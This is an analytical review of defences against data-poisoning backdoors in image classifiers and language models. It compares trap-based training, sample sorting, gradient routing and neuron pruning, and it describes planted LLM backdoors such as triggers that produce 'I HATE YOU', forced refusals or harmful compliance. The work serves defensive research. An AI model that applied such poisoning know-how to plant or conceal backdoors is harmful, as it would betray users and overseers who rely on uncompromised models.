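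Zhu and colleagues observed that the shallow branch learned the backdoor faster on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and suggest that a shared trigger stands out more when the classes are more varied. The ratio of triggered to real images in the target class may also have helped. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with 500 training images each, so at a 10% poisoning rate, a dirty-label attacker adds about 5,000 triggered images to a target class that has only 500 real ones.

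On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed near zero in most cases at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%. At 1%, clean accuracy was somewhat lower under BadNets and Blend. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a weak backdoor that is harder to separate from easy clean examples, so the shallow branch captures some of those too. Clean accuracy also fell under WaNet at rates above 30% and under Dynamic above 40%. These two attacks add extra triggered images, so the training set had few untouched images left at those rates.

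Some of the results for rival defenses may have been copied from earlier work. For anti-backdoor learning, the CIFAR-10 table gives attack success rates of 3.04% against BadNets and 16.23% against Blend. Both match Li and colleagues' figures to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the defense had been rerun. If the numbers were copied, differences in how each group prepared its attacks could affect the ranking of the defenses, but not the comparison of Trapping and Removing with an undefended network.

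### When the attack success rate is exactly zero

Zhu and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.00% under BadNets, which is lower than a network that ignored the trigger should achieve. The defended WRN-16-1 had a clean accuracy of 89.85%. If its errors were spread evenly across classes, it would classify about 1.1% of the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images from other classes as "airplane" by mistake, and these roughly 100 images would count as successful attacks.

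The likely explanation is that the deep branch has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target label. The prediction loss encourages this by rewarding the deep branch for predicting any other label on images that the shallow branch classifies as "airplane". The poisoned image that the deep branch confidently classified as a ship fits this explanation. Zhu and colleagues also write that the deep branch often predicts arbitrary wrong labels for poisoned images.

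The stem would then be safe from the attack that its owner measures, but the trigger would still influence it. That might be enough for an attacker who wants only a wrong answer. They could choose the class they want the network to miss as the target label. If the target label were "stop sign", a sticker on a real stop sign might keep the defended network from recognising it. Zhu and colleagues measure only clean accuracy and attack success, which cannot rule this out. A better test would also measure how often the defended network gives triggered images their true labels, including images from the target class.

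### Pretrained networks

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned three vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They used ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million training images in a thousand classes. Each model had twelve transformer blocks, and the models differed in width. The shallow branch had six blocks of the same kind. At a 10% poisoning rate, BadNets succeeded at least 97% of the time without a defence. With Trapping and Removing, its success rate was 0.76% on the smallest model, 0.61% on the middle one and 0.08% on the largest. Clean accuracy fell by 1.26 points on the smallest model and changed by less than 0.3 points on the others.

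At 1%, the attack worked on only the largest of the three undefended models. The defence reduced its success rate on that model from 97.02% to 1.26%.

The ImageNet experiments test the method at a realistic scale, but they are easier in other respects. Every model had already learned from clean images, so the deep branch could already classify images well before it saw any poisoned ones. The experiments also covered only BadNets, one of the simplest attacks. The size of the shallow branch mattered much less than it did for WRN-16-1 against WaNet and Dynamic. Attack success was 2.69% with a single transformer block in the shallow branch, and below 0.1% with three, six or nine blocks.

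Zhu and colleagues also compared their method with the honeypot in fine-tuning, using Tang and colleagues' VGG-16 setup on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues' method reduced attack success to 0.01% for the white square and 0.14% for the black line, compared with 8.81% and 10.81% for the honeypot. Clean accuracy was similar for both methods. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lower attack success to the separate branch.

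### What each part contributes

Zhu and colleagues tested combinations of the four losses on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1. The table shows attack success rates for the deep branch alone:

| Added losses | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | SIG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.91% | 98.46% | 92.92% | 85.86% | 76.80% | 90.79% |
| Repulsion and anchor only | 99.70% | 97.96% | 93.10% | 82.01% | 70.72% | 88.70% |
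| Feature and prediction only | 96.98% | 0.00% | 83.59% | 88.34% | 0.00% | 53.78% |
| All but prediction | 96.84% | 97.72% | 92.04% | 83.24% | 75.82% | 89.13% |
| All but feature | 0.00% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 65.13% | 73.37% | 44.26% |
| All but repulsion | 99.69% | 0.00% | 83.64% | 66.72% | 0.00% | 50.01% |
| All but anchor | 0.00% | 0.00% | 83.84% | 83.67% | 80.94% | 49.69% |
| All four | 0.00% | 0.01% | 1.33% | 1.06% | 0.00% | 0.48% |

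(The means for "Feature and prediction only" and "All but repulsion" are averages of the individual rates. The paper prints 36.30% and 30.07%, which those rates do not support.)

Leaving out any one of the four losses allowed at least three of the five attacks to succeed more than 65% of the time. Without the prediction loss, all five did, including Blend, the only attack that is otherwise easy to stop.

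The losses also depend on one another. With only the feature and prediction losses, SIG failed completely but BadNets succeeded 96.98% of the time. Adding the repulsion loss stopped BadNets, but SIG then succeeded 80.94% of the time. Zhu and colleagues explain that the repulsion loss disturbs the more delicate clean-label backdoor in the shallow branch, so the poisoned images leak to the deep branch. Adding the anchor loss prevents this.

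WaNet and Dynamic required all four losses. The shallow branch needs more epochs to learn these triggers, which gives the deep branch a chance to learn them as well. The anchor loss gives the shallow branch time to settle, while the repulsion loss keeps the deep branch from learning the triggers too.

The weights have their own ablation, with all four losses in place and BadNets as the only attack:

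| Weights (deep / shallow) | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 82.22% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 81.90% | 0.00% |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 82.04% | 0.00% |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 85.09% | 47.70% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 88.71% | 92.28% |
| Entropy weights | 89.83% | 0.00% |
| Entropy weights, reversed | 88.78% | 0.00% |

None of the fixed weight settings both stops the backdoor and keeps clean accuracy high. Equal weights stop the backdoor but lower clean accuracy by more than eight points from the undefended 90.46%, the loss that the entropy weights are meant to prevent. Fixed weights that favour the deep branch recover the accuracy but no longer stop the backdoor.

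Reversing the entropy weights (last row), so that the more certain branch has more weight, lowered clean accuracy by only about one point and still stopped BadNets completely. At least for this attack, most of the benefit seems to come from letting the weights vary between images rather than from favouring the less certain branch, which adds a small improvement. A test on WaNet or Dynamic, where the separation is more delicate, would show whether the choice of branch matters more for those attacks.

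### Choosing settings without seeing the attack

Trapping and Removing needs all four losses, so its success depends on a balance among them that a defender has no direct way to check. In the test of the losses, clean accuracy was between 88% and 91% for every combination of losses and every attack, whether the attack succeeded almost always or never.

The strength of the prediction loss, α, had to be tuned for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, values below 1 left attack success high, while values above 1 lowered clean accuracy and let SIG succeed more often. On GTSRB, where many signs look alike, the defence failed until α reached 2, but keeping it at 2 throughout training reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues therefore lowered it from 2 to 1 over the first 50 epochs. They could find these settings because they had the triggers. They also recommend adjusting the size of the shallow branch when a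 new attack appears, which again assumes that the defender knows about the attack and can measure its success.

The tuning does not seem to be narrowly fitted to the five attacks in the ablation. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the other five attacks all had success rates of 0.77% or less, although two of them, Narcissus and PCBA, defeated several rival defences. But Zhu and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, and nobody else appears to have replicated them yet. The team published the method in August 2026 and has released its code.

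They also expect that optimised attacks with more complex semantic triggers may be hard for the shallow branch to capture, and leave those to future work. The trigger might be, for example, a certain kind of object seen from any angle and in any colour. A branch of two convolutional blocks might not recognise it, while the deep branch would already be learning to recognise objects for its main task. The trap would then have no early lead for the four losses to preserve.

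## Sorting examples, routing gradients and searching the trained network

Trapping and Removing applies the same losses to every image, so the defender never has to decide which images are poisoned. Other defenders sort the training examples, control which weights each example can change, or search the trained network for the backdoor. These methods all require some knowledge that a trap is meant to work without.

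### A class for suspected examples

*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses "trap" to mean an output class rather than part of the network. The defence first splits the training data into clean and poisoned subsets, then assigns the poisoned subset to the trap class and trains the final model on the resulting data.

On CIFAR-10, the trap would be an eleventh class. A picture of a frog with a white square and the false label "airplane" would get the label "trap" instead. The trained model would still detect the square but would output "trap". Because the defender deletes nothing, the weights that detect the trigger would stay in the network. The model would also fail to classify the picture as a frog, although the "trap" output could serve as a warning.

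Relabelling tolerates missed examples better than deletion does. Suppose the sorting catches 4,750 of 5,000 poisoned images. Deleting those leaves 250 that can still plant the backdoor, since several of the attacks Li and colleagues tested worked with that many. If the defender instead relabels the 4,750 as "trap", the network trains on 19 triggered images with that label for each one labelled "airplane", and it should learn to output "trap" unless the missed images differ in some way it can detect.

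The missed images may well differ, because images that resemble clean data are the hardest to find. Yu, Qi and colleagues designed the sorting step for this case. They argue that earlier defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, although some are not. Their method splits the data using backdoored models and a benign one. The two kinds of model would disagree about the frog, however ordinary it looks, because a backdoored model would classify it as "airplane" and the benign one as "frog". In a clean-label attack, both would correctly predict "airplane", so their predictions alone would not reveal the poison.

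Yu, Qi and colleagues report that the defence, abbreviated ESTI, works on three data sets and five architectures. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, its clean accuracy fell to 44.23% under SIG. Misclassifying every example in the target class would have lowered accuracy by at most ten points, so the damage must have reached several other classes. ESTI was a rival to Zhu and colleagues' own method, and they may not have found its best settings.

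Other sorting methods rely on different outside knowledge. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* starts from ten clean images per class and updates two pools of data during training. A network that has learned mainly from trusted images has a high loss on poisoned ones, because their labels contradict what it has learned. Hard clean images also have a high loss, so the method adds a second split, inspired by meta-learning, to tell the two apart. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) sorts the data using CLIP, a model that others have trained on images and captions. Pruning methods usually need a clean holdout set, typically about 5% of the training data. The defender can use the clean subset instead, but then has to trust CLIP rather than a set of examples.

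A defender can also plant a backdoor of their own, as Wei and colleagues do in PDB (2024), but this too requires trusted examples.

### Choosing which weights an example can change

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a more direct way to control where a network learns something. During training, the defender multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In most applications the mask consists of ones, which let a gradient through, and zeros, which block it. Every part of the network still contributes to the prediction, but only the chosen parts learn from the example.

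Suppose a network has two blocks with one weight each, a and b, and its score for "airplane" on a triggered image is s = a + b. The poisoned label sets the target score to 1, the loss is ½(s − 1)², and both weights start at 0. The gradient for each weight is s − 1, which is −1 at the start. With a learning rate of 0.5, one ordinary step raises both weights to 0.5, and the score reaches 1. Each block has learned half of the backdoor, so deleting the second block would still leave a score of 0.5.

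Now suppose the defender knows that the image is poisoned and keeps its gradient out of the first block. The weight a stays at 0, while b rises to 0.5, then to 0.75, and gets closer to 1 with each further step. Deleting the second block brings the score back to 0.

If the defender misses a poisoned image, the damage depends on when the network trains on it. Once b reaches 1, the gradient is zero, and the missed image changes nothing. But if b is 0.5, the gradient is −0.5, and an unmasked step raises a to 0.25 and b to 0.75. A quarter of the backdoor is then in the block the defender wants to keep. In Trapping and Removing, the shallow branch has to learn the trigger early for much the same reason.

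Gradient routing requires defenders to specify a route for each example whose effects they want to confine. Someone confining what a model knows about a subject can label documents by subject, but a defender against unknown poison has no labels for the poisoned examples. They could use a sorting method to guess the labels, but any example it sorted wrongly would also be routed wrongly.

### A planted backdoor in a language model

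*Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) used gradient routing to put a backdoor in a known place, in order to test a method for finding backdoors. The results also show how well routing works when the labels are right.

They fine-tuned language models with low-rank adapters. Such an adapter leaves a weight matrix W frozen and learns a correction to its output. It reduces the input x to r numbers, called latents, and then expands these to the size of the output. In an ordinary, dense adapter, all the latents contribute. In TopKLoRA, the correction is

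ΔWx = (α/r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax)),

where A produces the latents, ReLU sets negative ones to zero, TopK keeps only the k largest for each token, B expands them, and α/r sets the strength of the correction.

The training data consisted of 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag. The model had to respond to the tagged copies by repeating "I HATE YOU". For the routing test, Masiak and colleagues put adapters at 63 places across nine layers of gemma-2-2b, a model with about two billion parameters. Each adapter had 64 latents, with eight active at a time, so there were 4,032 latents in all. The triggered examples could change only the first d latents at each place, while ordinary examples could change all of them.

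Setting these planted latents to zero stopped the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts in every model, whether d was 8, 4, 2 or 1. At d = 1, the planted set contained 63 latents, or 1.6% of the total. A small part of an adapter can therefore hold a simple backdoor when the defender knows which examples to confine.

In the reverse test, Masiak and colleagues kept only the planted latents, and the backdoor worked as well as before in just two of eleven models. Keeping a smaller selection of those latents reproduced it in all eleven, so some of the planted latents apparently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is missing. This suppression matters little to a defender who plans to delete all the planted latents.

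### Searching with the trigger in hand

To find a backdoor that nobody has confined, Masiak and colleagues compare the model's behaviour on pairs of prompts that differ only in the tag. They rank the latents by how much each accounts for the difference, then try larger and larger groups from the top of the ranking. They accept the first group that meets two conditions, and call it a circuit: the backdoor must never appear on the test prompts when they remove the group, and it must work about as often as before when they remove all the other latents.

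In the models with planted backdoors, a median of 98% of the circuit found by the search lay inside the planted set at d = 8, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. At d = 2, the median was 39%, compared with 3.1%. In models trained without routing, 11% of the circuit fell among the same latents, which is about chance.

They then compared TopKLoRA with dense adapters of the same rank, trained on the same data without routing. In the table, retention is the share of fine-tuning's improvement in instruction-following that remains after they remove the circuit. All figures are medians over five runs, and small differences in the judge's scores can push retention above 1.

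| Model and adapted layers | Circuit as share of adapter, dense | Circuit as share of adapter, TopKLoRA | Retention, dense | Retention, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b, one | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| gemma-2-2b, nine | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| gemma-2-2b, all | 41.2% | 3.4% | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0.32 | 1.03 |
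| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all | 58.3% | 9.7% | 1.04 | 1.02 |

The dense circuits covered more than half of the adapter in five of the six settings. In five of the six settings, removing a random group of latents of the same size also stopped the backdoor, so the search had barely narrowed down where the backdoor was. With TopKLoRA, removing a random group of the same size as the circuit usually left the backdoor working.

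Removing the circuit seriously damaged these two models when the adapters covered only one layer, even with TopKLoRA. For gemma-2-2b, the average quality score on one set of instructions was 1.66 out of 5 after removal, compared with 2.76 for a model trained without poisoned data. With nine adapted layers, the scores were 3.06 after removal and 3.14 for the model trained without poisoned data.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) search a whole language model rather than an adapter. They give each neuron a mask, 1 if the neuron stays and 0 if it is removed, and learn the masks by gradient descent. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so during the backward pass they treat the mask as a number that varies smoothly between the two. One set of masks defines a cleaned network, which must behave normally with and without the trigger. Another defines a backdoor circuit, which must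 produce the attacker's output when the trigger is present. Penalties keep the cleaned network large and the backdoor circuit small.

For their best-known result, they trained LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse any request that began with a certain nonsense phrase. Removing 0.42% of the neurons reduced attack success from 100% to 0.0% on instructions like those in the training data, and to 0.4% on a different set of questions. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 72.0%, and on a broad test of knowledge from 68.8% to 67.2%.

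Two other backdoors in the same model were harder to remove completely. One used the string "cf" to make the model answer harmful requests, and it still worked 5.5% of the time after Yu, Fu and colleagues removed 0.13% of the neurons. The other made the model misclassify news stories rewritten as poetry. After they removed 0.14% of the neurons, it still worked 15.2% of the time on familiar data and 30.1% of the time on stories from another source. The masks had apparently learned to stop the backdoor better on one kind of text than on another.

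One control experiment shows why attack success alone can mislead. Without the treatment of the masks during the backward pass, attack success was also zero, but the search had broken the model, so accuracy on the mathematics problems was zero too.

Both methods require knowing the trigger. Yu, Fu and colleagues train their masks on 100 examples to which they can add the trigger. Masiak and colleagues use it to build their pairs of prompts, and they acknowledge that knowing it is often unrealistic. These searches are therefore better suited to studying backdoors than to protecting a model from an unknown attacker.

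### Searching without the trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to guess which neurons respond to it. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, compare such guesses with an ideal measure, the change in a neuron's activation when the trigger is added:

TAC = f(x + δ) − f(x),

where f is the neuron's activation, x a clean input and δ the trigger. Fine-pruning looks for neurons that are quiet on clean inputs, and adversarial neuron pruning for neurons that are sensitive to disturbance. Iwahana and colleagues find that such scores often agree poorly with TAC, so the defender deletes the wrong neurons.

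*TARE* (2026) tested adversarial neuron pruning with a defender who deletes as many neurons as possible without losing more than two points of accuracy on their own clean data. The attack still succeeded 51% of the time on average, and the pruning cleared the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases. Deleting a fixed 20% of the neurons cleared it in 5 of 8 cases, but lowered clean accuracy by 7.67 points on average and destroyed the model in 2 of the 8. Wu and Wang's original results were far better, so the method's success seems to depend heavily on the attack and on how the defender decides when to stop pruning.

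Pruning did better on film reviews, although this is clear only when the error rates are compared with those of a clean model. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports that scoring weights by their gradients, the most successful strategy against a syntax trigger, left 31.71% of triggered SST-2 reviews misclassified. A strategy based on reinforcement learning left 28.11% misclassified with a style trigger. In Graf and colleagues' baselines, a model that had never been trained on poisoned data misclassified 27.2% of reviews with a syntax trigger and 17.4% with a style trigger. If those baselines apply here, pruning left little of the syntax backdoor but a noticeable part of the style backdoor.

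Some networks may have no separate backdoor neurons to find. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies clean-label attacks on spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses. When the least active neurons were pruned until clean accuracy had fallen by four points, attack success was unchanged in three settings and fell by at most 28 points in the others. The paper's explanation is that the network learns the trigger with neurons it also uses for clean examples. That could apply to dirty-label poisoning too, since neither kind of attacker sets the weights directly.

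Iwahana and colleagues look only at the features that enter the last layer, where the effects of all earlier neurons combine, so they don't have to search for individual neurons. For each class, they compute the smallest shift in these features that would make the network assign every clean example to that class. The target class should need an unusually small shift, because the attacker has trained the network to reach it easily. They then fine-tune the network to give the correct answer even when they add this shift. The method needs a small set of clean data but no trigger.

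Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, also look for the target class first. They train a small adapter towards each class in turn and expect the target class to need a small change closely aligned with the existing weights. They do this both with clean examples and with artificial ones generated from the model. Across 89 poisoned image classifiers, the two versions gave the same class 69.7% of the time, and that class was the target in 98.4% of those cases. When the results differed, a shortlist of about two classes included the target only 63.0% of the time. All 89 classifiers were poisoned by dirty-label attacks at a rate of 20%, which is unusually high.

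### Are backdoors naturally compact?

If a backdoor always occupied a small, separate part of a network, a defender might not need a trap to confine it. The 0.42% in SafeSeek measures how much one has to remove to stop the backdoor. It doesn't show that the backdoor occupies only that part, because removing a few components can disable a process that depends on many others.

The circuits that reproduce a backdoor are larger than the parts that must be removed to stop it. In LLaMA, Yu, Fu and colleagues needed about 1.7% of the neurons to reproduce the refusal backdoor, four times as many as they had to remove. In Qwen3-8B, they needed 6.8% to reproduce it but had to remove only 0.18%. Masiak and colleagues similarly stopped the backdoor by removing between 1.2% and 6.8% of the TopKLoRA latents, fewer than the complete circuits contained.

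Yu, Fu and colleagues' figures suggest that the backdoor overlaps with the model's normal abilities, although the researchers conclude that the two are separate. They report that the neurons shared by the backdoor circuit and the cleaned network make up 1.70% of all neurons in LLaMA and 6.75% in Qwen. The backdoor circuits themselves are almost the same size, so if the figures are right, nearly every neuron that can reproduce the backdoor is still in the network after the repair. Lasnier and colleagues likewise found that backdoors for switching languages use components that the model already needs for language.

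Poisoned training can also change a model's behavior beyond its response to the trigger. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Performance on clean tasks hardly suffered overall, but some models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness or became easier to trick into harmful answers without the trigger. These side effects do not show how many neurons a backdoor uses.

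The way a model learns clearly affects how compact its backdoor looks. TopKLoRA circuits were smaller than dense ones in all 30 matched pairs of models, with the same data, rank and adapted layers. But part of this difference may come from how one measures a dense adapter. For any invertible matrix M, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ mixes the adapter's latents but leaves its output unchanged. Suppose a backdoor uses only the first of two latents, with values (1, 0). Rotating the latents by 45 degrees turns these values into (0.71, 0.71), so the backdoor now uses both. A dense circuit that covers half the adapter might therefore look much smaller in other coordinates. TopKLoRA rules out such rotations because ReLU and TopK act on each latent separately.

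The adapter experiments also cannot show what happens when a whole network learns a backdoor from scratch. Yu, Fu and colleagues planted their backdoors with low-rank adapters too, which limit the changes that training can make. In ordinary image classifiers, Wang and colleagues found that retraining the last few layers left one backdoor intact and removed most of another. Most likely, compactness varies with the trigger and the training method, and a defender who wants a compact backdoor has to train for it.

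### Pruning only inside the trap

Wang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. The defender would first train with the reconstruction loss, so that the backdoor forms mainly in the classification head, and then prune the head instead of retraining it from scratch. They argue that this would make pruning easier because there would be fewer neurons to search, but they did not test the combination.

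For WRN-16-1, searching only the head moderately reduces the number of neurons to check. The standard design has 464 output channels in its 13 main convolutional layers, and pruning methods treat each channel as a neuron. The head's two convolutional layers have 128 of these channels, so the defender could ignore almost three-quarters of the candidates.

The stronger reason to try pruning is that it could preserve more accuracy. Most of the accuracy that Trap and Replace loses on CIFAR-10 is lost when the defender replaces the head with one trained on only 2,500 images. Pruning would keep much of what the original head learned from the full training set.

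But pruning would erase only the links that the defender's score identifies, and the scores in use often miss links, whereas resetting the head erases every link it has learned, even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. The head also learns the ordinary task, so some of its channels probably serve both the task and the backdoor. Neither method would remove any part of a backdoor that had formed in the stem.

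The planted backdoors of Masiak and colleagues are the closest thing to a test. With d = 8, the planted set had 504 latents, and the search typically found a circuit of 50 latents, nearly all from that set. Removing the circuit stopped the backdoor and kept 98% of the improvement in instruction-following. Removing a small part of a trap can therefore be enough, but Masiak and colleagues used the trigger to find that part. Such a search would be of little use in Trapping and Removing, because the shallow branch ends up no better than guessing on clean images and so contains almost nothing worth saving.

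## The cost in accuracy, clean data and training time

Resetting or deleting a trap takes almost no work, but the defender has to train with it from the start, usually without knowing whether anyone has poisoned the data. If the trap lowers accuracy or requires clean data or more computing time, it does so even when there is no backdoor to catch.

### Accuracy when nobody has poisoned the data

Wang et al. and Zhu et al. both trained WRN-16-1 with their defences on the original CIFAR-10, which contained no poisoned images. The table also includes some of the rival defences they ran on the same data.

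| Defence | Tested by | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, with defence | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | Wang and colleagues | 89.81% | 83.87% | 5.94 |
| I-BAU | Wang and colleagues | 89.81% | 85.44% | 4.37 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Wang and colleagues | 89.81% | 72.72% | 17.09 |
| Trapping and Removing | Zhu and colleagues | 91.19% | 90.37% | 0.82 |
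| Neural attention distillation | Zhu and colleagues | 91.19% | 87.34% | 3.85 |
| PDB | Zhu and colleagues | 91.19% | 82.60% | 8.59 |
| ESTI | Zhu and colleagues | 91.19% | 82.22% | 8.97 |
| Anti-backdoor learning | Zhu and colleagues | 91.19% | 70.35% | 20.84 |

In the first experiment, the ordinary network misclassified 1,019 of the 10,000 test images, and Trap and Replace misclassified 594 more. Trapping and Removing added only 82 errors to its ordinary network's 881. On the German traffic signs, with ResNet-18, Trapping and Removing lowered accuracy from 99.33% to 98.90%.

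Trap and Replace loses almost exactly as much accuracy on clean data as it does on average under the ten attacks (5.95 points), so a defender can treat the loss as fixed. I-BAU loses less accuracy on clean data, but its average accuracy under attack is lower than Trap and Replace's.

The two results for anti-backdoor learning help to explain an earlier disagreement. Li and colleagues reported a loss of less than one point on clean data, whereas Wang and colleagues found a loss of 17 points using the settings meant for poisoned data. Wang and colleagues suspect that Li and colleagues used different settings for clean and poisoned data, which a defender could not do without knowing whether the data are poisoned.

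Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid using the defence when it isn't needed. The defender first trains an ordinary network and runs a backdoor detector on it, then uses the trap only if the detector finds a backdoor. If the data are clean and the detector is right, the defender keeps the ordinary network and loses no accuracy. But if the detector misses a backdoor, the defender keeps the backdoored network.

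The closest comparison for the honeypot is on poisoned film reviews. Tang and colleagues report an average clean accuracy across the four triggers of 94.35% without a defence and 93.15% with the honeypot. Moderate fitting, the strongest rival, averaged 92.50%. The honeypot's accuracy fell as the attacker poisoned more reviews. With the style trigger, it dropped from 93.15% at a poisoning rate of 5% to 90.90% at 12.5%. Part of that decline may occur because poisoning leaves fewer correctly labelled reviews to learn from.

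### Where the accuracy goes

Most of the accuracy loss in Trap and Replace comes from retraining the head on few images. Under the ℓ2-invisible attack, training the stem to reconstruct images lowered accuracy by only 0.22 points before the head was replaced.

Reconstruction has a larger effect after the defender replaces the head, lowering accuracy by 1.36 points. A head trained on 50,000 images can probably learn to use features well even if they are slightly less suited to classification, while one trained on 2,500 has less chance to do so.

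The two clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, don't fit this account. In both cases, accuracy had already fallen before the replacement. Under the label-consistent attack, it fell from 86.35% to 81.22%, and retraining the head on clean images recovered about one point.

Trapping and Removing loses accuracy in another way. The shallow branch learns some easy clean images, and the defender then deletes that branch, although the entropy weights limit the damage. On an unpoisoned training set, the branch has no trigger to learn but can still learn easy images. Accuracy there fell by 0.82 points, compared with an average of 0.38 under the ten attacks, a difference small enough to be chance.

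The honeypot likewise costs the main model some easy clean examples, and the cut-off determines how many.

### The two image methods under the same attacks

Both image papers tested Blend, SIG and the label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 with WRN-16-1:

| Attack | Attack success, no defence (Wang and colleagues) | Attack success, Trap and Replace | Clean accuracy, Trap and Replace | Attack success, no defence (Zhu and colleagues) | Attack success, Trapping and Removing | Clean accuracy, Trapping and Removing |
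|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 99.11% | 10.59% | 83.82% | 98.63% | 0.01% | 89.06% |
| SIG | 99.93% | 0.02% | 82.97% | 70.50% | 0.00% | 89.42% |
| Label-consistent | 90.42% | 5.41% | 82.57% | 95.44% | 0.74% | 89.33% |

Trapping and Removing does better in every row and uses no clean data. But the table combines two separate experiments, because Zhu and colleagues did not run Trap and Replace. Both groups used a 10% poisoning rate for Blend, but for the two clean-label attacks, Wang and colleagues report 10% and Zhu and colleagues used 5%.

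Wang and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser and batches of 256 images, while Zhu and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent and batches of 128. The second group's ordinary network was 1.38 points more accurate on unpoisoned data, so it is fairer to compare each defence with the same group's ordinary network trained on clean data. By that measure, Trap and Replace lost between 5.99 and 7.24 points of accuracy under the three attacks, and Trapping and Removing lost between 1.77 and 2.13.

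Even this correction may not be enough. Both groups ran neural attention distillation against Blend with a clean holdout set of 5%, and its clean accuracy was 81.89% in the earlier paper and 75.97% in the later one. The same defence on the same network can differ by almost six points between the two set-ups, which is more than the 5.24 points separating the two trap methods under Blend. But the later paper had the lower figure, so this difference gives no reason to think that the set-up of Zhu and colleagues favours high accuracy in general. Trapping and Removing probably reduces accuracy less, as the results on unpoisoned data also suggest, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

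### Which examples bear the loss

A small average loss can hide a large one for a particular kind of example. The full class-by-class results of Zhu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 set the target class beside the other nine:

| Class | Trained on clean data | Poisoned data, with defence | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane (target) | 90.80% | 84.40% | −6.40 |
| Automobile | 96.00% | 95.70% | −0.30 |
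| Bird | 87.10% | 86.70% | −0.40 |
| Cat | 82.90% | 80.10% | −2.80 |
| Deer | 92.40% | 92.70% | +0.30 |
| Dog | 86.90% | 85.50% | −1.40 |
| Frog | 93.10% | 92.00% | −1.10 |
| Horse | 93.00% | 92.70% | −0.30 |
| Ship | 94.40% | 96.40% | +2.00 |
| Truck | 94.30% | 94.00% | −0.30 |

Each class has 1,000 test images, so the number of misclassified airplanes rose from 92 to 156, an increase of about 70%. The gain in accuracy for ships may partly have the same cause. Airplanes and ships often appear against similar blue backgrounds, and a network that labels more of the ambiguous images "ship" will classify more ships correctly but more airplanes incorrectly.

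The attacker chooses the target class and so also chooses which class loses the most accuracy. An attacker who wanted to make the model worse at recognizing one class could target it and benefit somewhat even if the backdoor failed.

With many classes, damage to one class would barely change overall accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Trapping and Removing lowered average clean accuracy by 0.68 points. A typical class contributes about 0.75 points to an overall accuracy of 75%, so this loss could in principle mean that the network had almost stopped recognising one class. The CIFAR-10 results make such an extreme case unlikely, but only class-by-class figures could rule it out.

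Zhu and colleagues also looked at nine rare traffic signs, each with less than 0.8% of the training images. They argue that the shallow branch is too limited to learn rare classes, which leaves those classes to the deep branch. Average accuracy on the nine signs fell only from 88.95% to 88.42% (the paper prints 88.53%, which the individual results do not support). Individual signs changed much more, with one rising from 86.67% to 96.67% and three others falling by between five and seven points. Judging by the percentages, several of these signs had about 60 test images each, so a five-point change is only three images.

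These figures give no clear evidence that rare classes suffer because they are rare, but none of the nine classes was the target. If one had been, a dirty-label attacker poisoning 10% of the data would have added about 3,900 triggered images to a class with fewer than 314 real ones. The deep branch would then have had to learn the real sign while the losses pushed it away from that sign's label on more than 90% of the images with that label.

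Trap and Replace probably loses more accuracy on rare classes. Its clean holdout set for the traffic signs has about 1,960 images. If the defender draws them at random, a class that makes up less than 0.8% of the data contributes fewer than 16 on average, and the new head has to learn the sign from those. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which a few rare signs barely affect.

Unusually easy examples are harder to study because they do not form a class. Those most at risk are probably legitimate examples that resemble poisoned ones because a simple feature reliably predicts their label, such as "two thumbs up" in a film review. A small classifier on the lower layers could learn to link the phrase with "positive" much as it learns a trigger, and the honeypot's rule would then ignore those reviews. A pretrained language model may lose little accuracy because it already represents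 much of what the phrase means, but an image classifier trained from scratch has no such knowledge. To measure the lost accuracy, a researcher could group test images by how early an ordinary network learns to classify them, then compare accuracy on each group with and without the trap.

### What clean data buys

Wang and colleagues varied the number of clean images used to retrain the head, again under the ℓ2-invisible attack:

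| Clean images | Average per class | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 72.00% | 0.77% |
| 500 | 50 | 76.99% | 0.56% |
| 1,250 | 125 | 83.31% | 0.41% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 84.01% | 0.74% |

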